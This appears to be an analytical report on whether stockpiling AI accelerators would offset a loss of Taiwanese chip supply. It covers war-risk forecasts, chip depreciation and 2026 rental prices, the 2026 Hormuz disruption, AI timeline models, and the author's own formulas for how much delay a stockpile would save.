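If there is no invasion by the end of 2027, those two figures imply a risk of about 10% a year for the following two years. In the made-up example used earlier, a 7.5% yearly risk was enough to justify buying an accelerator early and running it, but storing one unused required a risk of 32.5%. By that example, a company that believed Manifold's forecast would buy accelerators early and run them all.

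The risk to chip supply is higher than the risk of invasion, because a blockade could also keep chips on the island. The post expresses doubt that the Manifold markets count blockades, and other markets gave higher odds for a more limited conflict. A blockade might end after some weeks with the factories intact, and a modest reserve of chips would be of some use in that case. If the factories were destroyed, the reserve would run out long before anyone had replaced them.

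### The briefing of July 2023

In July 2023, CIA director William Burns and director of national intelligence Avril Haines gave a classified briefing to Nvidia's Jensen Huang, AMD's Lisa Su, Apple's Tim Cook and Qualcomm's Cristiano Amon. They said China's military buildup suggested it could be ready to move on Taiwan by 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't warned Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang, Tim Cook, and Lisa Su*, which relays a New York Times investigation.

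Cook told officials that he slept "with one eye open". But people familiar with the matter told the Times that Apple and the other large companies did not substantially speed up their commitments to buy American-made chips afterward. Tom's Hardware adds that Intel and Samsung lost out on US subsidies because they could not find customers for American-made chips.

The executives may have believed what they were told and still had little reason to act. Chips from a new American plant cost more, and a company that pays extra for them is at a disadvantage every year that there is no war. If a war does come, competitors that rely on the same factories all lose them. Nvidia and AMD, for example, would both be in deep trouble without TSMC, but neither would fall behind the other. The US government would bear the loss of the whole industry, so it has a much stronger reason to pay for protection than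 any of the companies it briefed.

### Do accelerators keep?

The companies could also have prepared by storing chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks "state-of-the-art chips are hard to stockpile" because they go out of date "in a matter of years or even months", so a company has to keep buying new ones to stay competitive. This matters to his proposal that chip-producing countries agree to withhold advanced chips from states that reject safeguards on AI. If chips stayed competitive for longer, a state could stockpile them before rejecting the safeguards.

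Physical wear is the smaller part of the problem. Chips hardly wear out in storage, but they do fail in use. When Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1 on up to 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and attributed 59% of them to the accelerators or their memory, according to its 2024 technical report. That is about one fault a year for every ten chips. Many of those chips presumably ran again after a restart or repair, so the share permanently lost must be lower.

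A reserve meant only to replace failed chips could therefore be small. Spares equal to one tenth of the fleet would last a year even if every fault permanently disabled a chip. A reserve meant to sustain growth would have to be much larger. The world's compute stock tripled in 2025, and a company that wanted to match that growth from its own reserve would have to store twice as many chips as it was running.

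Belfield worried that stored chips would age, and the figures partly support him. Epoch AI measured an average gain in performance per dollar of 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36 to 66%), but the gain varied from year to year. Chips bought in 2024 offered 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 offered 91% more than those bought in 2024. If a stored chip is worth what the same performance would cost new, one bought in 2023 lost about a fifth of its value in a year, and one bought in 2024 lost nearly half.

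AI chips have long aged quickly. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that 16-bit arithmetic per dollar rose 40.8% a year across Nvidia's data-centre chips from 2007 to 2025. Still, "months" is too pessimistic an estimate for their useful life. Epoch AI found that developers kept training frontier models on the leading designs for 2.3 to 4.5 years after release.

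An accelerator also has to move data, and memory speed per dollar has improved much more slowly, by 7.8% a year in the data that Del Sozzo and colleagues collected. Generating a model's answers depends heavily on memory speed, so an old chip should hold its value better for running models than for training them. The evidence is mixed, though. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, which suggests that the newest machines are better at this work than their arithmetic speed alone would indicate.

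### What old chips rented for in 2026

According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), rents for Nvidia's H100 rose after the company's next generation, Blackwell, arrived, although until late 2025 most people in the market had expected Blackwell's much cheaper computing to lower them considerably. By March 2026, cloud companies were renewing H100 contracts at the prices customers had agreed to two or three years before.

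Several series track these prices. SemiAnalysis surveys the market for one-year contracts. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) gives hourly prices from the trading platform Ornn. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* collects prices that 75 providers post.

| Accelerator | Kind of price | Earlier, per hour | Later, per hour | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | One-year contract (SemiAnalysis) | $1.70, October 2025 | $2.35, March 2026 | +38% |
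| H100 | Ornn (정) | $2.69, August 2026 | $3.28, September 2026 | +22% |
| Released 2024 or later | Posted, median (Sarı) | $2.12, October 2024 | $5.45, November 2026 | +157% |
| Released 2020 to 2023 | Posted, median (Sarı) | $1.35, October 2024 | $1.60, November 2026 | +19% |
| Older | Posted, median (Sarı) | $1.77, October 2024 | $1.06, November 2026 | −40% |

Reported rental prices depend on the measure used. In mid-October 2026, the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Sarı's medians also shift as providers add and drop models.

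It is clearer that rents have risen. H100 rents rose 35% between January and the autumn, and even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year, according to Andreessen Horowitz figures cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Nvidia told investors in November that some customers were renewing multi-year rentals of H100-generation chips at up to twice the original price, IT之家's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨* reports. Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm, both profit from the belief that chips hold their value, but Sarı's and SemiAnalysis's figures also show increases for chips of that age.

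The most surprising prices in 정's article are from September, when a B200 rented for only 2.1 times as much as an H100 but did about 2.3 times as much 8-bit arithmetic. Per unit of computing, the four-year-old H100 was slightly more expensive than its successor. Renters were also paying for memory. The H200, whose advantage over the H100 is larger memory that is about 40% faster, rented for 39% more.

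The bottom row of the table is good evidence for Belfield's argument. Cards from before 2020 lost 40% of their rental value during the worst shortage the market has had, so scarcity doesn't stop cards past a certain age from losing value.

All of this happened while better chips were arriving in record numbers. Belfield was considering a state that loses access to new chips while everyone else keeps upgrading. If a war closed TSMC's factories, by contrast, an old H100 would stop falling further behind the newest chips, and people who could no longer buy anything better would bid for it.

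Prices in China, where buyers are already mostly cut off, give some idea of how high buyers might bid after a cut-off. A B300 system that cost about $600,000 on the international market sold there for 18.5 million yuan in October 2026, or 4.6 times as much, according to a Financial Times report relayed by IT之家. In the earlier example, a price rise of that size after a cut-off would make it worthwhile to store an accelerator at a yearly risk of 11%, close to what the Manifold odds imply. But part of the Chinese price presumably pays for the legal risk of getting the machine into the country, which would not apply elsewhere.

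A war would also make customers poorer. A 2022 study commissioned by the chip industry projected that a severe disruption in Taiwan would cut US economic output by 11%, according to Tom's Hardware. In a slump that deep, many companies would spend less on AI, and some companies that borrowed to buy accelerators and rent them out would fail. Old chips would be scarce, but fewer customers might be able to pay for them.

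The high rents of 2026 also made idle chips expensive to keep. An owner who stored an H100 for a year instead of renting it out at $2.74 an hour would give up $24,000 in income before costs, almost as much as the $26,000 that Epoch AI uses as the chip's 2025 price. Belfield is right that accelerators are hard to stockpile, but in 2026 lost income was a bigger obstacle than ageing.

It also helps explain why the July 2023 briefing changed so little. During a shortage, developers already buy every accelerator they can get and run it immediately. A 10% annual risk of war gives them another reason to buy chips, but it doesn't increase the number available.

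### Power and space

A large reserve of chips is nearly impossible in normal times because a powered building would have to be kept empty for them. This would be less of a problem after a worldwide cut in supply, because many large data centres would already be well under construction when the attack came, and builders would go on finishing them even though the chips meant for them never arrived. Some of these projects would stall because their power and cooling equipment also contains Taiwanese chips.

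Old chips would be a poor use of the new space because computing per watt in leading designs rises about 40% each year. A site filled with two-year-old chips would deliver about half the computing its owner had planned.

A power shortage can also create an unintended stockpile, because chips that arrive before the electricity does sit in a warehouse. They are a cheap reserve, since the owner has already paid for them and without power they couldn't earn rent anyway, but the reserve lasts only until the site is connected. Companies can also keep the machines they replace with better ones, which costs them only the resale value. There aren't many of these, because all the chips delivered before 2025 made up just a third of the world's stock at the end of that year.

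### What exists and what is planned

The largest known pile of idle accelerators in November 2026 was the roughly 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. If world deliveries have grown 2.5-fold since the end of 2025, they are now about 10 million H100-equivalents a quarter, and the Hong Kong chips equal five or six days of those deliveries.

Company inventories are not the same as reserves. Nvidia reported $19.8 billion of inventory at the end of October 2025, nearly four months of its cost of sales at the time, but that included raw materials and unfinished chips. The unfinished chips would be worth little if the factory meant to finish them had closed, and any in Taiwan might not get out.

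Many governments hold oil reserves, but none is known to hold a reserve of accelerators. Cost may be part of the reason. Buyers worldwide spent about $60 billion on accelerators in the last quarter of 2025, based on a sum of Epoch AI's figures. If a government had bought and stored that many, the stockpile would have lost about $20 billion in value within a year at the average rate of chip progress. The government would also have taken those chips away from its own companies.

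By comparison, the CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion in subsidies for chip factories in the United States. Governments have reason to prefer a factory to a stockpile of chips, because a factory is useful every year whether or not there is a war, and it doesn't lose half its value when Nvidia releases a new design. The drawback is that factories take a long time to build.

TSMC opened an advanced plant in Arizona in late 2024 and began making 4-nanometre chips there in early 2025, including dies for Nvidia. It has committed over $100 billion to more plants, packaging and research in the United States. But Powers-Riggs and Bresnick report that, as of August 2025, dies made in Arizona still had to be sent to Taiwan for packaging before customers could use them. They thought the United States was unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030.

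As with Huawei's dies and memory, the scarcest input limits how many AI chips can be finished. If Taiwan were lost before the Arizona packaging plant opened, American dies and Korean memory would pile up because there would be too few places to join them. Until that plant opens, more packaging capacity outside Taiwan would protect supply better than another die plant. TSMC's plants in Japan and Germany would help less with AI chips, since the company designed the first of them mainly for older kinds of chip used in cars, cameras and industrial equipment.

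| Preparation | Status | What it would provide if Taiwan stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators already delivered | Exist: about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | Full computing power where installed, and no growth |
| H200s in Hong Kong | Exist: about 600,000 in November 2026 | Under a week of world deliveries, with permission to move them |
| Nvidia's inventories | Exist: $19.8 billion in October 2025 | Only the chips that are finished and outside Taiwan |
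| Arizona dies | In production since 2025 | Nothing until someone packages them |
| Arizona packaging | Planned in August 2025 | Nothing until it opens |
| Government reserves of accelerators | None known | Nothing |

Chip plants outside Taiwan might also affect whether a war happens. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick point out that China can hurt American AI by seizing or blockading the island only while the US depends on chips made there. Each plant that opens in Arizona weakens this threat, so a Chinese government that cared mostly about AI would have a reason to act before the plants are ready.

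They don't think China cares mostly about AI. Taiwan's status is a political question for Beijing, the Chinese economy is fragile, and recent corruption scandals have raised doubts about the army. China's leaders may also think that American talk of superhuman AI is hype. *Taiwan war timelines* goes further and says there is a decent chance that a war, if it comes, will be over something other than AI. In that case the Arizona plants would do little to cause or prevent the war, but would reduce the damage.

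### A real disruption: the Strait of Hormuz

In 2026, a war in the Persian Gulf cut off supplies that chipmakers need. The US and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February, and most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz stopped. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (10 April 2026) examined how this would affect AI if the strait stayed closed for many more months.

Of the blocked goods, liquefied natural gas and helium mattered most for chip factories. The closure cut off about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas, and gas prices in Europe and Asia rose about 70%. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea get 30 to 40% of their electricity from gas. The closure also cut off about a third of the world's helium, mostly from Qatar. Chipmakers use helium to cool wafers and to keep other gases away from them.

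Epoch AI thought neither shortage was likely to stop chip production, because chipmakers could pay far more than other users. TSMC used about 8% of Taiwan's electricity in 2024, but its bill was around $3 billion, under 3% of its revenue. Power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten the factories. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a full year's closure would almost quadruple European gas prices. Rationing was a possible danger, but Epoch AI expected governments to cut off other industries first, and Taiwan said an unnamed major gas producer had assured it of supplies.

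The helium figures are similar. Chipmaking uses about 24% of the world's helium, by one estimate, and two thirds of the supply was still available. That was more than enough for chipmakers if they outbid hospitals and laboratories and the helium could reach South Korea and Taiwan.

South Korea said in April that it had enough helium to last through June, about four months from the start of the war. Meanwhile, SK Hynix and Samsung were arranging supplies from the United States, which produces about as much helium as the Gulf. The reserve only needed to last until shipments arrived from elsewhere, which is much easier than storing enough to outlast the war.

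The US and Iran agreed to a two-week ceasefire on 8 April, but shipping had not meaningfully resumed a day later. Later accelerator sales show no sign of a stoppage. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter, roughly 65% more than in the second, according to Epoch AI. Given its production times, TSMC must have begun most of those chips between mid-March and mid-June, when gas and helium should have been hardest to get. Accelerator rents rose in 2026, but the rise had started the previous autumn, and SemiAnalysis attributes it to demand and memory prices.

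The war did more direct harm to data centres. Iran attacked Amazon and Oracle sites in the Gulf, disrupting Amazon's service, and threatened to destroy the gigawatt-scale site under construction for OpenAI in the United Arab Emirates. Accelerators installed before a blockade would be safe from it, but missiles could still destroy them, so a company buying early because of Taiwan should consider where to put them. Epoch AI thought the most important effect on AI might be financial, because Gulf investors had reportedly promised up to $300 billion to AI projects and their oil income had dropped.

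A conflict over Taiwan would be harder to get through than a gas or helium shortage, for two reasons. First, chipmakers could outbid other industries for gas and helium, but accelerator designers short of CoWoS packaging could only outbid one another. Second, South Korea's helium had to last only until another supplier could deliver, whereas accelerators stored against the loss of TSMC would have to last until factories elsewhere could operate without Taiwan. If Powers-Riggs and Bresnick are right, that will be 2030 at the earliest.

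## How much time a stockpile would save after a loss of chip supply

A stockpile couldn't make up for years of lost TSMC output, but it might still let AI reach a given level of capability sooner. Few forecasters have estimated how long losing Taiwan's factories would delay AI, and none of the models described below includes chips bought in advance.

### What forecasters have written about a Taiwan war

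*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is the most detailed attempt to account for war in an AI forecast. It defines transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. The forecast multiplies ten probabilities, including a 70% chance that no war would delay such AI past 2042. That figure comes from a 40% chance of a severe war by then and a 75% chance that the war would cause a long enough delay.

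Most of the 40% comes from the risk of a conflict between China and Taiwan. Six superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, put the five-year risk of such a conflict turning deadly at 14%, which extrapolates to 36% over 15 years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raised their own figure because they thought rivals would be more likely to attack a country that was close to building such AI. The risk of losing the chips would then be highest when developers most want them. China's leaders might look for ways to slow American AI if they believed a breakthrough was near, according to an analysis in Lawfare.

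The risk of war contributes little to the paper's low final estimate of 0.4%, since removing it raises the estimate only to about 0.6%. The 75% also depends on when one expects the AI to arrive. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that if it came by 2043, it would probably come near the end of the period, so a delay of a few years would make it miss the deadline. They advise readers who expect it within five or ten years to use a substantially lower estimate of the risk.

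They expect that such an event, however likely it is, would drastically reduce TSMC's output for AI developers for many years, even if its buildings survived. Engineers might refuse to work, foreign suppliers might disable the software in its machines, or China might keep the chips for its own customers. Samsung, Intel and TSMC's foreign plants would take over some of the work, but would have no free capacity, and moving a chip design to another company's process takes time.

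*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* criticizes most AI forecasts for treating a conflict over Taiwan as something that AI would cause. The overall forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, don't mention a conflict. In another cited scenario, China doesn't blockade the island until 2034, and then only because of US cyberattacks on Chinese AI development. The post calls it reasonable to leave outside shocks out of a model, but asks forecasters to say when they do so and to estimate how likely the shocks are.

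Kokotajlo replied that the post misrepresented his dates, but he didn't dispute its complaint about war. As the post concedes, the dates affect that complaint, because a forecaster who expects AI to transform the world by 2028 leaves little time for an unrelated war to come first.

The website for AI 2027, a detailed scenario of AI development by Kokotajlo's group, describes exercises that explore how events might continue from April 2027. Taiwan is sometimes invaded in these exercises, though most still end with superintelligence. A commenter on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* asked the group to publish the rules of the exercise or revise the scenario's compute forecast. An exercise can show what people might do in a war, but not how many months the war would delay AI development.

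Estimates of how long recovery would take vary widely. The post on Taiwan war timelines cites a report estimating that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a discussion suggesting that world microprocessor production would fall to its early-2000s level for perhaps 15 years. One commenter expects a milder slowdown than a 2022 estimate implied, because TSMC's Arizona plant has since started production.

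### Compute in the forecasting models

Forecasting models usually take the supply of compute as given. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) is a good example because it has only eight parameters. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that. It also assumes that the number of researchers doubles every year until 2029. The model then calculates how fast software improves and how much AI research the software can do by itself.

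METR did not include a war in its model, though anyone could run the model with a lower path for compute. METR found that the relative importance of researchers and compute had little effect on the date, because both were growing quickly. This would no longer hold if a shock stopped the growth of either one.

METR concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. A wall here means something like slower growth in compute and staff around 2030, with no breakthroughs and nothing useful left to spend money on. A Taiwan war could stop compute growth years before 2030 even if the other conditions weren't met, and METR doesn't estimate when superhuman AI researchers would arrive in that case.

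Other models' results would also change if a user entered a cut in compute. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes two predecessors, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE, in which the compute available for experiments helps determine how fast software improves.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) is the closest published work on a slowdown. It studies what happens if OpenAI's spending on compute grows more slowly from about 2028, as the company had projected. The paper doesn't consider a war or a stockpile, but its web app converts any path of compute into a forecast of AI capability, so a user could enter a path that reflects both.

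### A model of the delay

The model below is this report's own calculation, not a published forecast. Its growth rate comes from Epoch AI's estimate for newly sold computing capacity, and the other values are assumptions.

Suppose the world's compute stock grows by a factor of G a year, and let g be the natural logarithm of G. Deliveries then run at g times the stock per year. When the shock comes, they fall to a share f of their level at that moment and stay there for D years. If no chips wear out, the stock ends the shortage at 1 + fgD times its size at the start. Growth then resumes at the old rate. The delay is:

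delay = D − ln(1 + fgD)/g

The second term is the time that the same growth would have taken without the shock. If G is 2.5, so that g is 0.92, and deliveries fall to 30% of their old level for three years, the stock grows by a factor of 1.82 over that period instead of nearly 16. Growth by a factor of 1.82 would normally have taken about eight months, so the world loses the other 28 months, or 2.3 years.

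Now suppose buyers had acquired extra chips before the shock, equal to a share s of the world's stock:

time saved = ln[(1 + s + fgD)/(1 + fgD)]/g

Three extra months of deliveries come to 23% of the stock, so s is 0.23. That saves only about six weeks. The stock keeps growing during the shortage, though slowly, so by the end the extra chips add only 13% to it. In normal times, the stock grows by that much in about six weeks.

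A reserve equal to three months of deliveries would be very large, about 10 million H100-equivalents at the rate estimated earlier for November 2026. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would save about three days.

| Deliveries during the shortage | Length of the shortage | Delay | Saved by three extra months of deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 years | 3 years | 2.7 months |
| 30% of the old level | 20 months | 1.3 years | 1.9 months |
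| 30% | 3 years | 2.3 years | 1.5 months |
| 50% | 3 years | 2.1 years | 1.2 months |
| 30% | 15 years | 13.2 years | 0.6 months |

A long shortage lengthens the delay and makes the stockpile less useful. A bigger stockpile saves more time, but less than in proportion to its size. Stockpiling an extra year of deliveries would save a little over five months in the three-year case.

Factories outside Taiwan would save more time than the stockpile. If they kept deliveries at 50% of the old level instead of 30%, the delay would shrink by about three and a half months, more than twice what the stockpile saves. This is mainly because they would supply more chips than the stockpile holds. Over three years, the extra 20 percentage points add up to about seven months of deliveries at the old rate. But construction would have to start years before the shock, and the chips would arrive gradually, whereas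 the stockpile is available on the first day.

The 30% is a guess. Deliveries would probably be much lower than that in the first year, while other factories took over Taiwan's work. But the stock at the end depends only on the average, so a year with no deliveries followed by two years at 45% would leave the same stock as three years at 30%.

The growth rate hardly affects how much time a stockpile would save. With Epoch AI's older estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year, three extra months of deliveries would save 1.4 months instead of 1.5. Faster growth makes the reserve larger, but the world would also have needed less time to acquire the same chips.

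### When AI reaches the level during the shortage

The calculation so far measures progress by the compute stock alone. Better algorithms also get more out of the same chips, so forecasters often multiply compute by algorithmic efficiency and call the result effective compute.

This changes the value of a stockpile if AI would reach the capability in question before the shortage ends. Suppose deliveries have stopped completely and algorithms improve at a rate a, the natural logarithm of their yearly growth factor. Only algorithms now bring the capability closer. An extra stock of chips does the work of some of that improvement, so it brings the date forward by:

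time saved = ln(1 + s)/a

Stockpiling three extra months of chip deliveries saves about two months if algorithms improve threefold a year, and six if they improve only 1.5-fold. The stockpile saves more time when algorithms improve slowly because developers then have no other quick way to make up for the missing chips.

The stockpile would save less time if some chips kept arriving during the shortage. If deliveries continued at 30% of their earlier level, having the stockpile would let AI reach a capability 1.4 months sooner when algorithms improve threefold a year, and 3.1 months sooner when they improve 1.5-fold a year. Both figures are for a capability that AI would otherwise reach 18 months into the shortage.

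METR assumes that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year in January 2026, but calls this an educated guess. Whitfill and colleagues estimate growth of about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold. With no chip deliveries, the stockpile would save almost four months at the bottom of that interval and three weeks at the top.

Algorithmic progress also affects the delay for capabilities that AI reaches only after the shortage. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year throughout, regardless of the number of chips, effective compute would recover faster than the stock of chips. The delay in the main example would fall from 28 months to about 13, and the saving from the stockpile would fall from about six and a half weeks to three.

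### Do algorithms slow when compute does?

Researchers need compute to test their ideas. A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so experiments have to be large enough to be informative. A developer whose stock of chips stops growing can still run experiments, but the remaining ideas may be harder to find or need larger tests.

Whitfill and colleagues express this in an equation borrowed from the economics of innovation:

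dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the efficiency of algorithms and E is the compute used for experiments. β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better, and λ measures how much additional experiments help. The growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E, so halving the growth rate of experiment compute eventually halves the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency.

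They apply this to the "time horizon", METR's measure of the longest tasks an AI can complete with a given reliability, based on how long the tasks take a skilled person. In their model, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute. Under OpenAI's projected spending, AI that succeeds half the time at month-long tasks arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that succeeds 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown starts.

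A complete stop in deliveries would be harsher than that. But algorithms would not stop improving on the day of the shock, because researchers would still have all their existing chips. If E stays constant, the equation gives:

A(t) = A(0) × (1 + βat)^(1/β)

where a is the rate of improvement just before the shock and t is the time since then in years. METR puts β between 0.3 and 1. At the midpoint of 0.65, algorithms that were improving threefold a year would be improving at a rate of about 1.9-fold a year after one year, 1.6-fold after two and 1.4-fold after three.

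Slower research makes the stockpile more valuable, particularly late in the shortage. The extra chips may also speed up research. The table below assumes that the stockpile holds three extra months of deliveries and that deliveries then stop completely. The last column also assumes that research depends on compute alone and that λ/β is 0.95, an estimate that Whitfill and colleagues cite.

| When AI would otherwise reach the capability | Saved if algorithms keep improving threefold a year | Saved if algorithms slow | Saved if algorithms slow and the extra chips speed up research |
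|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year after the shock | 2.3 months | 3.6 months | 4.6 months |
| 2 years after | 2.3 months | 5.1 months | 7.4 months |
| 3 years after | 2.3 months | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |

The last figure is more than six times the month and a half in the main example, for the same number of chips. It applies only if supply stops completely for three years, algorithms depend heavily on compute, and the capability is one that AI would have reached just before supply returned.

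The evidence that research depends so heavily on compute is thin. Whitfill and colleagues tested part of their theory on two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family use much the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. Across 30 data points, a single slope relating training compute to time horizon explained 91% of the variation within the groups, or 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently the developers had trained each model. This supports the idea that more training compute lengthens the time horizon by a steady proportion, but it doesn't show whether researchers find fewer new algorithms when their compute stops growing.

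Historical data can't settle the question either. Compute and capability both grew at fairly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so forecasters couldn't observe what happens to algorithmic progress when compute stops growing.

AI progress depends on researchers as well as chips. When Whitfill and colleagues include the number of researchers in the equation, halving the growth of compute slows the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The change is small because they assume that compute grows much faster than the number of researchers and also improves models directly through training. METR likewise gives compute most of the weight in research, between 65 and 88%.

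The larger disagreement is about AI that does AI research. Whitfill and colleagues rule out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own algorithms ever faster without needing more chips. If that were possible, a loss of chip supply would delay AI much less once the process had started, and a stockpile might matter mostly for helping a developer reach that point.

METR's model assumes that AI takes over a growing share of research and does its share so quickly that only the remaining human work limits the pace. That may be reasonable while compute grows 2.6-fold a year. In a shortage, the AI systems doing research would need the same accelerators as experiments and services for paying customers, and a developer would have to decide which of them to slow down.

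China's experience in 2025 is the closest thing to a real test, and it suggests that algorithms can improve a good deal without ever-larger training runs. But Chinese developers could learn from American companies whose compute was still growing, and a worldwide loss of supply would leave no such companies to learn from.

Developers would also try harder to save compute if they couldn't buy more, so a model fitted to data from years when chips were plentiful may overestimate the slowdown. Algorithms would probably still improve during a shortage, but more slowly each year.

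### Where the extra chips come from

The examples so far assume that buyers can get three extra months of deliveries. While factories are running at full capacity, early orders only change who owns the chips, so s stays close to zero for the world as a whole.

A single buyer can still have a large s. Suppose a company or country with 5% of the world's compute stock doubles its holding just before the shock by taking chips that would have gone to others. This would take only about three weeks of world deliveries. If everyone's deliveries then follow the main example, the buyer saves almost six months. The others start the shortage with 5% fewer chips and reach any given level of compute about 12 days later than they otherwise would have.

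The effect of a stockpile on the most advanced AI therefore depends on who buys it. Six months gained by a leading developer would advance the frontier, and the frontier would not be delayed if companies that use AI for customer service lost twelve days. But a leading developer could also gain time without a stockpile, by outbidding other users after the supply loss. If OpenAI and Anthropic raised their combined share of the world's compute from 20% to 40% this way, they would gain about nine months.

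A company that buys three months' worth of chips early and then orders nothing for three months ends up with no more chips than if it had kept to its usual schedule, so it has no extra stock if the shock comes later. To stay protected, it has to remain three months ahead, so its early purchases must grow as fast as its needs.

Extra chips lose most of their benefit if they are bought long enough before the shock, even if the buyer never cuts its later orders. Suppose the world somehow acquired an additional three months of deliveries a year before the shock and then bought as usual. Its stock would have grown 2.5-fold by the time of the shock, so s would fall from 0.23 to 0.09 and the saving from a month and a half to about 19 days. With a two-year gap, the saving would be eight days.

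But chips that arrive early and go straight into service speed up progress before the shock. The world would be up to 2.7 months ahead of schedule as long as it had 23% more compute than it otherwise would have. Algorithms that researchers find with the extra chips also remain useful after the shock. The stockpile formula leaves out this benefit because it counts only the chips that exist when supply stops.

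The model also simplifies the end of the shortage. In its formula, the stock resumes growing 2.5-fold a year from whatever size it has reached, so extra chips at the start lead to extra deliveries forever. In reality, factories wouldn't produce more chips just because their customers already owned more.

If deliveries instead return to their pre-shock level and then grow 2.5-fold a year, whatever the size of the stock, the stockpile saves 1.3 months for a level of compute that the world reaches one year after the shortage ends, two weeks for one it reaches after two years, and about six days for one it reaches after three. The delay caused by the shortage grows towards the full three years, because the factories have lost three years of expansion.

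A fast recovery would make the stockpile irrelevant even sooner. If deliveries jumped straight back to where they would have been without the shock, the world would be less than six months behind after a year, and the stockpile would have saved about two days. So many new chips would be arriving that a stockpile equal to three months of prewar deliveries would add little.

For the world as a whole, the saving depends most on whether early orders lead to extra production. If they don't, s and the saving are both zero, however long the shortage lasts and however slowly algorithms improve. An individual buyer can still stockpile by buying chips that would otherwise have gone to others. For that buyer, the largest uncertainty is how much algorithms would improve during the shortage, since three extra months of its own deliveries could save anything from a few weeks to most of a year.
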